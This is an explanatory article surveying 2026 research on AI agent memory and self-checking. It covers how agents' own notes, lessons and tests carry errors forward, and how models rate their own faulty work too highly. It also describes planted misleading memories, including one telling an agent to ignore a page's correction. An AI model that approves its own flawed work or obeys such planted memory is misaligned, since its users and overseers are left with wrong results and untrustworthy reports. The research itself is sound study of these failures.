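| Sharon hopes to set up a sports academy. Separately, she has a supportive social circle. | Sharon is actively building the academy, and her circle supports the effort. | A hope became an activity, and general support became support for one project. |
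| Tim is learning the violin. He has been playing the piano again for about four months. | Tim has been learning the violin for about four months. | The four months moved from the piano to the violin. |
| A car owner has swapped engines and is learning about body modifications. | The owner has transformed the car with engine swaps and body modifications. | Something the owner was learning about became something done. |

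The note about Tim passed the check against its own citations and failed only when the auditors saw more of the conversation. Citations can therefore make a sound note look unsupported or an unsound one look sound.

The change from "hopes to" to "is building" resembles the change from "may be 500" to "is 500". Liu and Zhao also tracked how often a note changed an event's stated status as planned, uncertain or complete. This happened in 15.8% of Gemma's notes and 12.0% of Qwen's on first writing, and the rates rose steeply when the models rewrote their notes.

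This kind of error is hard to detect when the parts of a note are true. In one experiment, Qwen3-30B accepted 88% of notes whose parts were each plausible but whose combined claim had no support. When the researchers replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant text of the same length, it accepted 10% of the same notes. The model apparently detected that the parts were present but not that they were unconnected. When three open-weight models screened real notes for the memory store, they accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and the method of checking.

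The share of unsupported notes is an estimate. Models made most of the judgements, although they agreed with human reviewers on 96% of a sample, and a search limited to twelve extra passages can miss one that supports the note. Discarding every doubtful note could also make an agent fail more often, since some of them may be correct. When Liu and Zhao replaced a correct note with a distorted one, a model's failure rate rose by 84 to 93 percentage points on questions that depended on the distorted detail. Withholding a correct note raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed it.

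### Lessons drawn from chance

Agents also save notes about what they did and how it turned out, to help later runs. But a run can go badly by chance even when the agent made the right choice. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such bad luck affects a model's next decision through the lessons it writes.

The study used 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that cost the same and differed only in reliability. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, the better one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent had picked one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the outcome, either a success or a temporary error such as a brief server outage.

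A model then wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions adapted from ReasoningBank, a published method for agents that learn from experience. A fresh session of the same model received the task, the full log, the previous run's result and one saved note. It then chose a tool for the next run.

One failure should hardly affect the choice between the two tools. In a sample task, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60.4%). One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only to 83.8% (202 of 241). The lesson also adds no evidence, because the writer based it on the log and the previous result, and the new session can see both.

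On average, the eleven models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when the note was a lesson from a chance failure of the better tool. With an irrelevant note, they did so in 0.4% of cases, although they still had the information about the failure. The rate was also 0.4% when the note was a lesson from a success. The 11.6% average covers large differences between models.

| Model | Chose the worse tool, lesson from a chance failure | Chose the worse tool, irrelevant note |
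|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% |

Part of this may be reasonable caution, since a reader who doesn't know that failures are independent could take a recent one as a sign that the tool is still broken. Half of the logs included a note that failures were independent one-off events. In those tasks the lesson raised the rate of worse choices by about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 points where the log had no such note. But caution doesn't explain why the lesson would strengthen the suspicion, because the reader already knew about the failure without it.

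The printed lessons suggest how it happened. In one task, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that when a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. That is sensible advice in the middle of a failed run. The next session ignored the lesson's stated condition and applied it at the start of a new run, choosing a tool that had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs over one that had succeeded in 309. In another task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure "is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool.

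In this experiment the log was accurate, the agent had made the right choice, and the failure was real but carried almost no information. The error began either when the writer drew a lesson from the failure in the summary, or later, when the reader applied a sound lesson where it did not apply. Each model read only its own lessons, so the results cannot show which. They also don't show whether the advice itself caused the error or the models counted the failure twice, once in the result of the previous run and once in the lesson. Readers given the same lessons chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time when they learned instead that the previous run had succeeded.

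Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, the models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. ReasoningBank's instructions may explain part of the difference. After a failure, the writer has to consider why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes something was wrong with the run. When Nakayashiki used a single instruction for both outcomes and allowed the writer to conclude that nothing needed to change, the 11.6% fell to 3.1%.

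Kwon's finding about confident wording does not extend to every setting. Instead of a lesson, Nakayashiki sometimes gave the new session an unexplained order to call the worse tool first on every run. Seven of the eleven models almost never obeyed it. Kwon's agents had only the note to go on, but these models also had a log that contradicted the order. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 were among the seven, yet both followed lessons drawn from bad luck in more than a tenth of cases. These two models, at least, were more likely to follow a note that gave reasons than a confident order without them.

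### The self-confirmation trap

The error can also begin with the agent's own action. *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a single agent that carries out a task, judges whether it went well and decides what to remember. The paper defines the self-confirmation trap as mistaking "wrong-but-self-consistent trajectories" (sequences of the agent's steps and what it saw in response) for successful experience and building up the error through memory.

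In one example from a customer-service test, an agent tries to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate. It doesn't realise that the airline's rules forbid using certificates to change an existing reservation, so it keeps trying. Each step makes sense given the agent's belief that certificates are valid. When the same agent reviews the run, it may see a reasonable attempt, approve it and save the method as a lesson. The next time a customer wants to change a flight, it retrieves the lesson and makes the same mistake.

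Zhu and colleagues write c for whether a run was correct and v for whether the agent approved it, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. The trap arises when P(v = 1 | c = 0), the probability that the agent approves a flawed run, is high. The higher this probability, the weaker the agent's approval is as evidence that a run was correct. If an agent approves 95% of its correct runs and 20% of its flawed ones, approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. If it instead approves 90% of the flawed ones because it reviews them with the same mistaken belief, the ratio is about 1.06 and approval is almost no evidence of correctness, yet the saved lesson looks the same in either case.

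The certificate story illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, because the published excerpts show an agent attempting the forbidden payment but no saved lesson that endorses it. A later version of the paper counts a case as a trap only if the agent made an error and also stored a lesson justifying it. In that version, Zhu and colleagues test such lessons on retail customer-service tasks where human annotators had confirmed the trap. With the bad lesson in place, the agent repeated the error in 50% of 60 runs. The figure fell to 30% when the researchers removed the lesson and to 20% when they corrected it. They chose these cases because they contained a trap, so the figures don't show how common traps are. The agent still made the error in some runs without the lesson, which suggests that the lesson reinforced a mistake the model was already prone to make.

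## What happens when an agent keeps reading notes it wrote

Suppose the agent with the note "the request limit is 500 per minute" answers a question about the limit and saves its answer. The store now holds two notes that give 500. The new note adds no evidence because the agent based it on the old one, but the agent's next search will find more apparent support for the figure. Over months of use, the agent could repeat this hundreds of times.

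In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured where an agent ends up when it keeps reading notes it wrote. They added the first false note to the store themselves and did not study how such a note arises.

### A store that only grows

Each run concerned one invented fact, such as a figure of 68.91M for a company named Baldrix Holdings. The store began with ten records, some with the true figure and the rest with a false one that differed in one digit. At each of 150 steps, a program drew eight records at random, prompted the model for the figure and added its answer to the store as a new record, without deleting any old ones. The prompt contained no warning that records might be wrong, and no label showed which ones the model had written.

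If a fraction f of a store's n records is false, a new false record raises f by (1 − f)/(n + 1), and a new true record lowers it by f/(n + 1). In the main runs, nine of the ten starting records were false. If the model writes only false answers, f rises to 19/20 after ten steps and to 159/160, or 99.4%, after 150. It can never reach 100% because the one true record stays in the store.

That record does little good by then. A random draw of eight of the 160 records includes it only 5% of the time, and the other seven records in that draw are false.

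By the no-minting principle, the 150 new records also add no information about the company to what was in the first ten. A careful reader who knew this would be exactly as sure as before, while a reader who counted records would see the balance go from 9:1 to 159:1.

### The copy function

The model's contribution to this process is its tendency to repeat what it reads. Chen and colleagues call this the copy function, γ(φ), which is the probability that the model gives a false answer when a share φ of the records it has just retrieved are false. They measured it by counting answers during the runs. The table shows five open-weight models, each tested on the same 44 invented facts.

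| Model | 1 of 8 records false | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 68% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 70% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 3% | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | too few cases | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The models repeated the false figure more often as its share of the retrieved records grew. False answers added to the store therefore make further false answers more likely.

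With four true and four false records, four of the five models gave the false figure only 3% to 27% of the time, even though the company is invented and no model could know its true figure. This is probably a selection effect. All these runs began with nine out of ten records false, so a run could reach an even split only if the model had already been writing the true figure. The results in the middle columns therefore come largely from facts where something about the true figure, perhaps just the look of the number, made the model more likely to write it.

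To test whether the copy function is enough to explain the outcomes, Chen and colleagues replaced each model with a random rule that gave false answers at the measured rates. For every model, the simulated share of runs that ended mostly false was within nine percentage points of the real share. When they measured the rates on half of the facts and used them to predict the outcomes for the other half, the average error was about seven or eight points. Predictions based on only three facts were much less accurate. For Gemma, the predicted share of runs that ended mostly false was 8.5%, and the real share was 68%.

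The copy function also gives a threshold for whether a rare falsehood spreads. Suppose one record in a hundred is false and the agent retrieves eight. The false one is among them about 8% of the time. If the agent repeats it with probability γ in those cases, then 8% × γ of its new records are false. The false share grows only if this is more than the present 1%, so γ has to be above one eighth. For k retrieved records the condition is

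γ(1/k) > 1/k.

An agent that reads eight records at a time can thus spread a falsehood even if it rejects a lone false record 80% of the time. Reading more records at a time makes spread more likely, because each falsehood is more likely to be among them. With 20 records, the agent would have to reject a lone false one 95% of the time to keep the falsehood from spreading.

### Two outcomes and a misleading average

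Chen and colleagues ran the process 220 times across the five models, each time starting from a store that was 90% false. The final false share was about 31% or lower in 39 runs and above 51% in 173. Only eight runs ended in between, compared with about 45 if the results had been spread evenly.

Two of Gemma's runs ended very differently, although in both, seven of the first eight records it read were false. In one run it still answered with the true figure and went on to write the truth in 148 of 150 steps, which brought the share of false records in the store down to 7%. In the other it answered with the false figure and never wrote the truth, so the store ended with 159 of its 160 records false, the maximum possible.

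The average final share over all 220 runs was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten points of it, so the average is a poor forecast for any single agent. It was an even worse forecast when Gemma began with one false record in ten.

| False records among the first ten | Runs | Ended mostly false | Average final false share | Runs that ended between 31% and 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 46% | 0 |
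| 3 | 20 | 70% | 68% | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 75% | 72% | 0 |
| 9 | 44 | 68% | 72% | 2 |

In the top row, the average falls in a range where no run ended.

Chen and colleagues tested whether part of the gap in the middle came from the design, since each answer is usually either the true figure or the one planted falsehood. They replaced the model with a coin that gave false answers at a fixed rate, whatever the store contained. With that rate set at 30%, 113 of 300 runs ended between 35% and 50% false, so the gap depends on the model copying more as the store gets worse.

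Much of the outcome depended on which fact a run was about, although Chen and colleagues compare it to a coin flip. The fact and its false version accounted for 58% of the variation in where the 220 runs ended, and the choice of model for 6%. In the top row of the table, half the runs ended mostly false, although Gemma's measured copy function predicts that a lone false record among eight should almost never spread. A single curve for each model seems to hide large differences between facts. Some false figures prevailed even when nine of the ten starting records contradicted them.

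The top row is also the clearest evidence of bad judgement, because the store starts 90% true and becomes mostly false. A reader who knows nothing about a company and sees seven records for one figure and one for another should answer with the majority. Following the majority could explain why a store that starts 90% false stays false, but not why a mostly true store becomes mostly false.

### Well-known facts and larger models

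When the facts are invented, a model has no prior knowledge that might help it reject a falsehood. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 36 real capitals from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used another real capital as the false answer. They first measured how often the models knew each answer without any records to read.

The models were less likely to repeat a false record when they knew the fact well, but they still often repeated it. When all eight records gave the wrong capital, the models repeated it 71% of the time for the third of facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for the third they knew best. With invented facts, they repeated the error every time all the records gave the same false answer.

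In 353 of 360 runs that began with one false record in ten, the threshold correctly indicated whether the share of false records would rise or fall. But Chen and colleagues measured the copying rate during the same runs, so this is closer to an explanation than a forecast. A rule that always predicted a fall could also have been right in as many as 341 runs, because only 19 ended with mostly false records.

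That figure of 19 in 360, or about 5%, is far below the 50% for Gemma with invented facts and the same starting balance. The models and the type of falsehood differed, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Still, one bad note is unlikely to change an agent's answer about a famous capital. But agents often keep notes about facts that training can't have taught the model, such as a user's preferences or the request limit of a private service. Those facts are more like the ones about Baldrix Holdings than the ones about capitals.

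Chen and colleagues expected larger models to resist, and predicted before testing that fewer than half of those models' runs would end with a mostly false store. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on invented facts, starting with a store in which nine in ten records were false. Claude ended with a mostly false store in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20, or 85.0% of runs combined. The paper's one-page summary gives the rate "at frontier scale" as 78.6%, but that number matches the result for the five smaller models (173 of 220 runs).

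These results show that size alone does not prevent the problem, but they provide little evidence about whether the larger models reason worse. When nine in ten records are false and a model has no other knowledge, accepting the majority is sensible. Starting with one false record would have been a better test. Both models are also much less capable than current commercial models.

### How the agent searches its notes

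The random draw in these experiments is unusual. Many memory stores use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to rank records by how closely they match the question. Chen and colleagues replaced the random draw with this kind of search. Across the two models with enough usable runs, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% when one starting record in ten was false, and rose from 93% to 100% when nine in ten were.

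The ranked search tends to return the same records at every step. In one check it returned an identical set of eight on 59 consecutive steps, while the random draw never did. The model then keeps seeing the same evidence and giving the same answer, so the store moves towards whichever side it started on. This protects a mostly true store, but the search may never return a correction. Since the question doesn't contain the answer, the search has no way to rank a true figure above a false one.

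The percentages in the earlier tables therefore apply to random retrieval and can't be assumed to hold for a commercial product. Chen and colleagues say this themselves, and they make no claim about how often real stores fail this way.

The researchers are unusually open about what went wrong. They fixed their criteria before collecting data, then graded 87 results, marking 37 as failed, withdrawn, undecidable or otherwise limited. Several early findings came from too few facts. In the first 15 runs, eight stores ended mostly true and seven mostly false, but this near-even split disappeared in the 220 later runs. In 12 of the first 15 runs, whether the share of false entries had risen or fallen after two steps matched the outcome, but the researchers' first explanation for this was wrong. They also tried four ways of keeping the store accurate, with mixed results. They plan to release their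 code and records only after a journal or conference accepts the paper, so outsiders can't yet check the grading.

### When notes can be changed or deleted

The ceiling is 159/160 only because the store never loses a record. An agent that can overwrite its notes can delete the last true one, leaving the store entirely false, or delete the false ones and recover completely.

Chen and colleagues contrast their results with RoMeRL, a 2026 study of stores in which new entries replace old ones. In those stores, entries keep switching between right and wrong, but the share of wrong entries settles at a steady level, so an average is meaningful. Many real stores are in between, because they keep everything but show the agent only a limited window.

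One advantage of keeping every record is that the truth remains recoverable. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false and asked models about each fact eight times, with a new random draw each time. Gemma was right on 19% of single attempts, but at least one of its eight answers was right for 63% of the facts. A model can therefore score low on single attempts even when the store still holds the answer, whereas deleting records may remove the answer.

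Overwriting notes helps only if the agent can find out which ones are wrong. In Kwon's tests, for instance, the memory products kept Alice's old access level when her access changed outside the conversation.

A bad note may also keep affecting an agent after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. An agent follows a faulty rule and saves a record of what it did. Someone deletes the rule but not the record. When the agent later looks through its records for lessons, it sees that it acted as the rule required and infers the same rule again. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, spread over several tasks, because the agent treats its own past actions as evidence of what works.

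Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared memory designs over ten rounds of updates. They used three open-weight models and three simulated settings: household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. The table shows averages across the nine combinations.

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons it has drawn | 49.0% |
| Lessons and records of past runs | 49.3% |
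| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Records, plus lessons drawn for one task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Agents did better with any of these memories than with none, so rereading one's own history is not harmful in general. Unlike in Baldrix Holdings, each record here includes whether the task succeeded, which is new evidence from the environment.

Records alone did better than lessons alone in seven of the nine combinations, as we would expect if lessons carry errors forward. But lessons also leave out detail that records keep, which could produce the same gap. The design in the last row has a further advantage because it learns from past results which of four ways of using the records suits each task. The direct evidence that lessons reproduce errors is a statistical association between earlier and later lessons, which is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

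Feedback from the environment doesn't help if the agent explains it wrongly. *Honest Lying* (2026) examines agents that retry a failed task after writing a note about what went wrong. Some wrote a false diagnosis and kept acting on it in later attempts, despite contrary evidence from the task. These notes hurt performance in some environments that the agents could otherwise solve. When the researchers replaced the open-ended diagnosis with failure signals that a program extracted from the run, the share of notes that mentioned the correct object rose from 0% to 86%.

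### Wrong advice that stays in view

A note that stays in the context while the agent works can also do repeated damage within one task. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, studied this with agents that operate websites. The researchers supplied the memories, so the agents were not reading their own mistakes. Each memory gave brief advice on what to do and what to avoid. Some of the advice was helpful, and some was plausible but wrong for the task.

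They used 77 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites such as shops and forums, and showed the agent the wrong advice at every step. Another model judged whether the agent's first action followed the advice. The success rates below cover only the tasks where it did.

| Model | First action followed the wrong advice | Success without the advice | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |
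| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |

The better models followed wrong advice about as often as the weaker ones. Only the drops for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3 Flash are clearly larger than chance would produce. The researchers also picked these tasks because memory changed the outcome for at least one of the two Qwen models, which probably exaggerates the effect.

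A second test, MemTrapBench, therefore uses 231 longer browser tasks that were not selected by outcome. Wrong advice lowered the success rates of all four models reported. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 32.9% to 6.9%, and Qwen3.5-9B from 10.8% to 1.3%. Advice about an unrelated task changed success rates by less than three percentage points, so the extra text alone did not cause the drops.

Chen, Bai and Yuille conclude that stronger agents suffer more damage. Stronger agents' success rates do fall by more percentage points, but mainly because they start higher. Gemini lost 79% of its successes, while the weaker Qwen3.5-9B lost 88%.

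In one group of tasks, the website displayed an explicit correction, but the agent's memory contained an instruction to ignore it. Three of the four models failed every task with this memory, whereas without it they had solved between 4% and 25%. The agents wrongly gave more weight to old advice, written without knowledge of the page, than to new evidence from the page itself.

Some runs of the two Qwen models departed from the path the agent took without a memory. Of these, 7% to 15% later returned to that path when the advice was wrong, compared with 27% to 42% when it was helpful.

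Qwen3.5-27B did significantly worse when the wrong advice stayed in view than when it appeared only at the first step. The agent may have counted the same advice again each time it read it, or the advice may have misdirected later decisions simply because it was still visible. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Moving the advice from the standing instructions to the bottom of each web page changed the drop in performance by no more than half a point.

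A separate benchmark, also named *MemTrapBench* (2026), contains a small example of the same problem. A model asked to make 24 from 8, 2, 2 and 0 found 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!) when it had no memory, but failed when its memory contained a misleading history.

These tests use memories designed to mislead. When Chen, Bai and Yuille instead gave two Qwen models automatically generated memories on all 684 WebArena tasks that don't involve maps, one model's score fell 1.9 points and the other's rose 1.7. Ordinary memories evidently do much less harm than the worst ones, though they didn't help much in this test.

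### Agents that stop making progress

An agent may also keep the same view of a problem because nothing it does changes that view. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "belief trapping" for an agent that continues to act without making meaningful progress. An agent can be trapped in this sense even if all its beliefs are true, because its open questions remain unresolved.

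Their system keeps a written summary of what the agent believes and a list of what it still has to find out or do. After each step it looks back over the last eight. Let P be the share of open items at the start of that window that are still open, S the share of steps with no progress, and R a measure of how often the agent returns to an earlier view. The system reports trapping when

P × max(S, R) ≥ 0.75.

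If every item is still open and six of the eight steps made no progress, the product is exactly 0.75 and the agent counts as trapped.

On RCA-100, a set of 103 software failures that the agent has to diagnose, the system detected this trapping in 74% of runs with the model Kimi K3 and 53% with GLM-5.3. Kimi still diagnosed slightly more failures correctly (51.5% against 49.5%), so a trapped agent can recover. In these runs, the system helped by telling trapped agents to stop repeating themselves and look for evidence that would settle the open question. Without that step, accuracy fell by five to seven percentage points, depending on the model.

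Trapped agents behaved differently across tasks. In medical diagnosis, 78% of the trapping was static, meaning that the agent's view stayed the same after it asked the patient new questions. In RCA-100, the most common pattern, at 56%, was drift, in which the agent kept learning things irrelevant to its open question. In household tasks, agents most often got stuck in loops.

An agent can collect evidence without learning from it. In one case, Kimi was trying to find out whether an inventory service had become slow because it was waiting for its database or because its own program was overloaded. Kimi kept searching the logs, but what it found was about equally likely under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. After the system stepped in, Kimi made three more unhelpful moves and then checked processor activity, which had risen during the incident. That favoured an overloaded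 program, and Kimi went on to submit the correct diagnosis.

Luo and colleagues' measure would miss many cases of self-confirmation. In diagnostic tasks, it counts any large change in the agent's confidence as progress, even one towards the wrong answer. An agent that has wrongly marked its question as settled has no open items left, so the system would not report it as trapped.

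## Agents checking their own work

Kimi K3 reached its diagnosis by looking at processor activity, because the two explanations it was considering predicted different readings. An agent's check on its own work must likewise give different results depending on whether the work is correct. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write code, run tests and report that the tests pass. Researchers can compare those reports with the results of tests the agent never sees.

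### When a passing test is evidence

A passing test is evidence that code is correct only if the test is more likely to pass when the code is right than when it is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence when the test and the code share an error, because the faulty code produces the output that the test checks for.

Suppose a specification promises free delivery on orders of "$50 or more". A coding agent misreads this as "more than $50" and writes code that charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50. It then writes a test that expects this charge, and the test passes. If the agent had read the specification correctly, its code and test would both have been correct, and the test would still have passed. Because the pass was certain either way, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the agent read the specification correctly.

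Now suppose that the agent makes this misreading one time in ten, and that someone else may write the test.

| Who writes the test | Both read correctly | Both misread | Probability that the code is right after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, from its own reading | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| A new session that repeats half of the agent's misreadings | 85% | 5% | 94% |
| An independent tester who also misreads one time in ten | 81% | 1% | 99% |

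In the remaining cases, only one of the two has misread the specification, and the test fails. The agent sees the same passing test in all three rows.

The agent's own test still has some value, because it would probably have failed if the agent had, for example, typed the wrong variable name. A self-written test can therefore be good evidence against slips like this even when it is no evidence against a misreading.

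### Tests written after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well models' tests catch faults in code the models have already seen. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks, and kept faults that were hard to expose. The tests caught about 14% of these faults when the faulty program appeared as the model's own earlier reply in the same conversation, and 25% when the model saw only the task description in a new conversation.

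Both rates are low. Even if correct programs always passed the tests, they would be only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as buggy ones in the first arrangement and 1.3 times as likely in the second. Ordinary bugs are easier to catch than these.

The detection rate seems to fall because the model sees the code, rather than because it wrote the code. When the researchers pasted the code into a new conversation alongside the task description, the rate fell by 13.2 percentage points on average, about as much as when the code was in the model's own reply. Asking the models to reason first or to question their draft tests did not restore the rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had to question its drafts and 4,374 from the task description alone, but the smaller set caught more faults. Both sets ran about the same share of the code, so the difference probably lies in the results the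 tests expected. A model looking at faulty code may mistake what the code does for what it should do.

A tester's knowledge of the task matters even more. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) gave models short requests that left out some rules, such as how to handle invalid input. Thirty of 48 drafts were faulty. A separate tester model, which never saw the code, then wrote tests from different information.

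| What the tester received | Faulty drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The request, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full specification as a list of rules | 30 |

Before testing, a draft had a 38% chance of being correct. Passing the first kind of test did not raise that chance, because every faulty draft passed too. A draft that passed the edge-case tests had at most a 60% chance of being correct, because 12 faulty drafts passed along with the 18 correct ones.

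The last two rows mainly show the value of new information. The full specification contained rules that the model writing the code had never seen, so it could not have tested for all of them, however careful it was. On eight algorithmic tasks with complete descriptions, the models made no errors in 45 valid attempts, so better tests would have had nothing to catch.

Writing more tests made little difference to how many real software issues agents fixed. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 agent runs on 500 issues from open-source Python projects. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its runs and solved 359 issues (71.8%), while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 317 (63.4%). When told to write test files, GPT-5.2 did so for over 90% of the issues and still solved 359.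 When told not to, Kimi solved 304, a drop that could be due to chance, and read about half as much text.

The agents could still run a project's existing tests or try out code without saving a test file, so this does not show that checking is useless. Many of the new files also checked little. On average, they contained more lines that printed a value than lines that compared one with an expected result. A printed value exposes an error only if the agent recognises it as wrong, and an agent that has misread the specification may not.

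### When later work builds on a missed error

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tracked the consequences of missed errors in ten coding agents, using models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent worked through chains of 20 requests on real projects. Every request started a new conversation, and the agent continued from the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests graded each step, but the agents did not see the results. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

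The agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains. Much of that drop is expected, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would complete 20 separate requests without a mistake only 36% of the time. The 51% also includes chains where the agent made a mistake but repaired it by the end.

Agents failed requests about twice as often when their earlier work had left the code broken as when the code was sound. Part of this is because hard requests tend to follow one another, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents started from the human developers' code. Agents eventually got only 14% to 33% of the failing tests to pass. When hidden tests had confirmed their earlier work, agents did only one point worse on average with their own code than with human code, so the harm came from undetected errors rather than from who wrote the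 code.

### Rating a patch in one's own turn

Agents also check their work by rereading it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the outcome of this check depends on where the work appears in the conversation. Models wrote patches (sets of code changes) for real software issues, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The models then rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, with the conversation arranged in three ways.

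- The patch appeared in the user's message in a new conversation.
- The patch appeared in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating.
- The model wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply.

Models rated the same patch higher when it was in their own turn than when it was in the user's message, and the increase was larger for patches that did not work. Their ratings therefore separated good patches from bad ones less well. Khullar and colleagues measured this separation with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 when the patch was in the user's message, 0.92 when it was in the model's previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same reply.

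Telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues put a related set of insecure patches in the user's message and attributed them to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other, but they shifted clearly when the patch was in the model's own turn.

However, position alone was not enough, since the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when a model rated another model's patches in the same positions. The strongest effect required both the position and text the model had written itself, so recognizing its own text may contribute. In the multiple-choice experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, position alone did raise confidence, perhaps because a short answer has too little style to look like someone else's.

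A developer who tests a reviewing model only on patches by other authors would miss this problem. Moving the patch into a new conversation is a simple remedy, but it does not guarantee a good review. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, without telling the models who had written them. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No model accepted correct work more than 15 percentage points more often than wrong work. At that limit, a reviewer that accepts 80% of wrong implementations is at most about 1.2 times as likely to approve a correct implementation as a wrong one.

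A difference in the faulty code may explain why these results look incompatible with an AUROC of 0.99. Khullar and colleagues' models wrote each patch in one attempt, so many of the bad patches may have been obviously wrong. In the BOBA study, the agents that wrote the wrong implementations could run code and tests before submitting their work, and any errors left after testing are likely to be hard to spot by reading the code.

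### Correcting a user's error but not one's own

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In the first case, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the second, the user only asks the question, and the model continues from its own reply, which already contains "The answer is 3."

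Tsui defines a model's self-correction blind spot as 1 − a/b, where a is its accuracy when the error is in its own reply and b is its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. A model with 20% accuracy in the first case and 80% in the second has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

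Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which seldom show a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. Further training on 5,306 examples of such corrections reduced the blind spot of a small Llama model by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, had a small blind spot or none.

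Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it does not measure how often models miss their own errors in practice. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known the right answer to the rest. Moving an error from a model's answer to the user's message also changes more than its apparent author, because a user's message calls for a new reply, whereas a model may stop if its own answer already looks complete.

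Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, asked the model to check its reasoning in every case, which removed that last difference. They planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning. In some runs they also repeated it verbatim as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in a memory block. Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the wrong step in 16.7% of runs when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, and in 70.0% when it also appeared as a memory entry. Repeating the step inside the reasoning added only 6.7 percentage points. A general warning that earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

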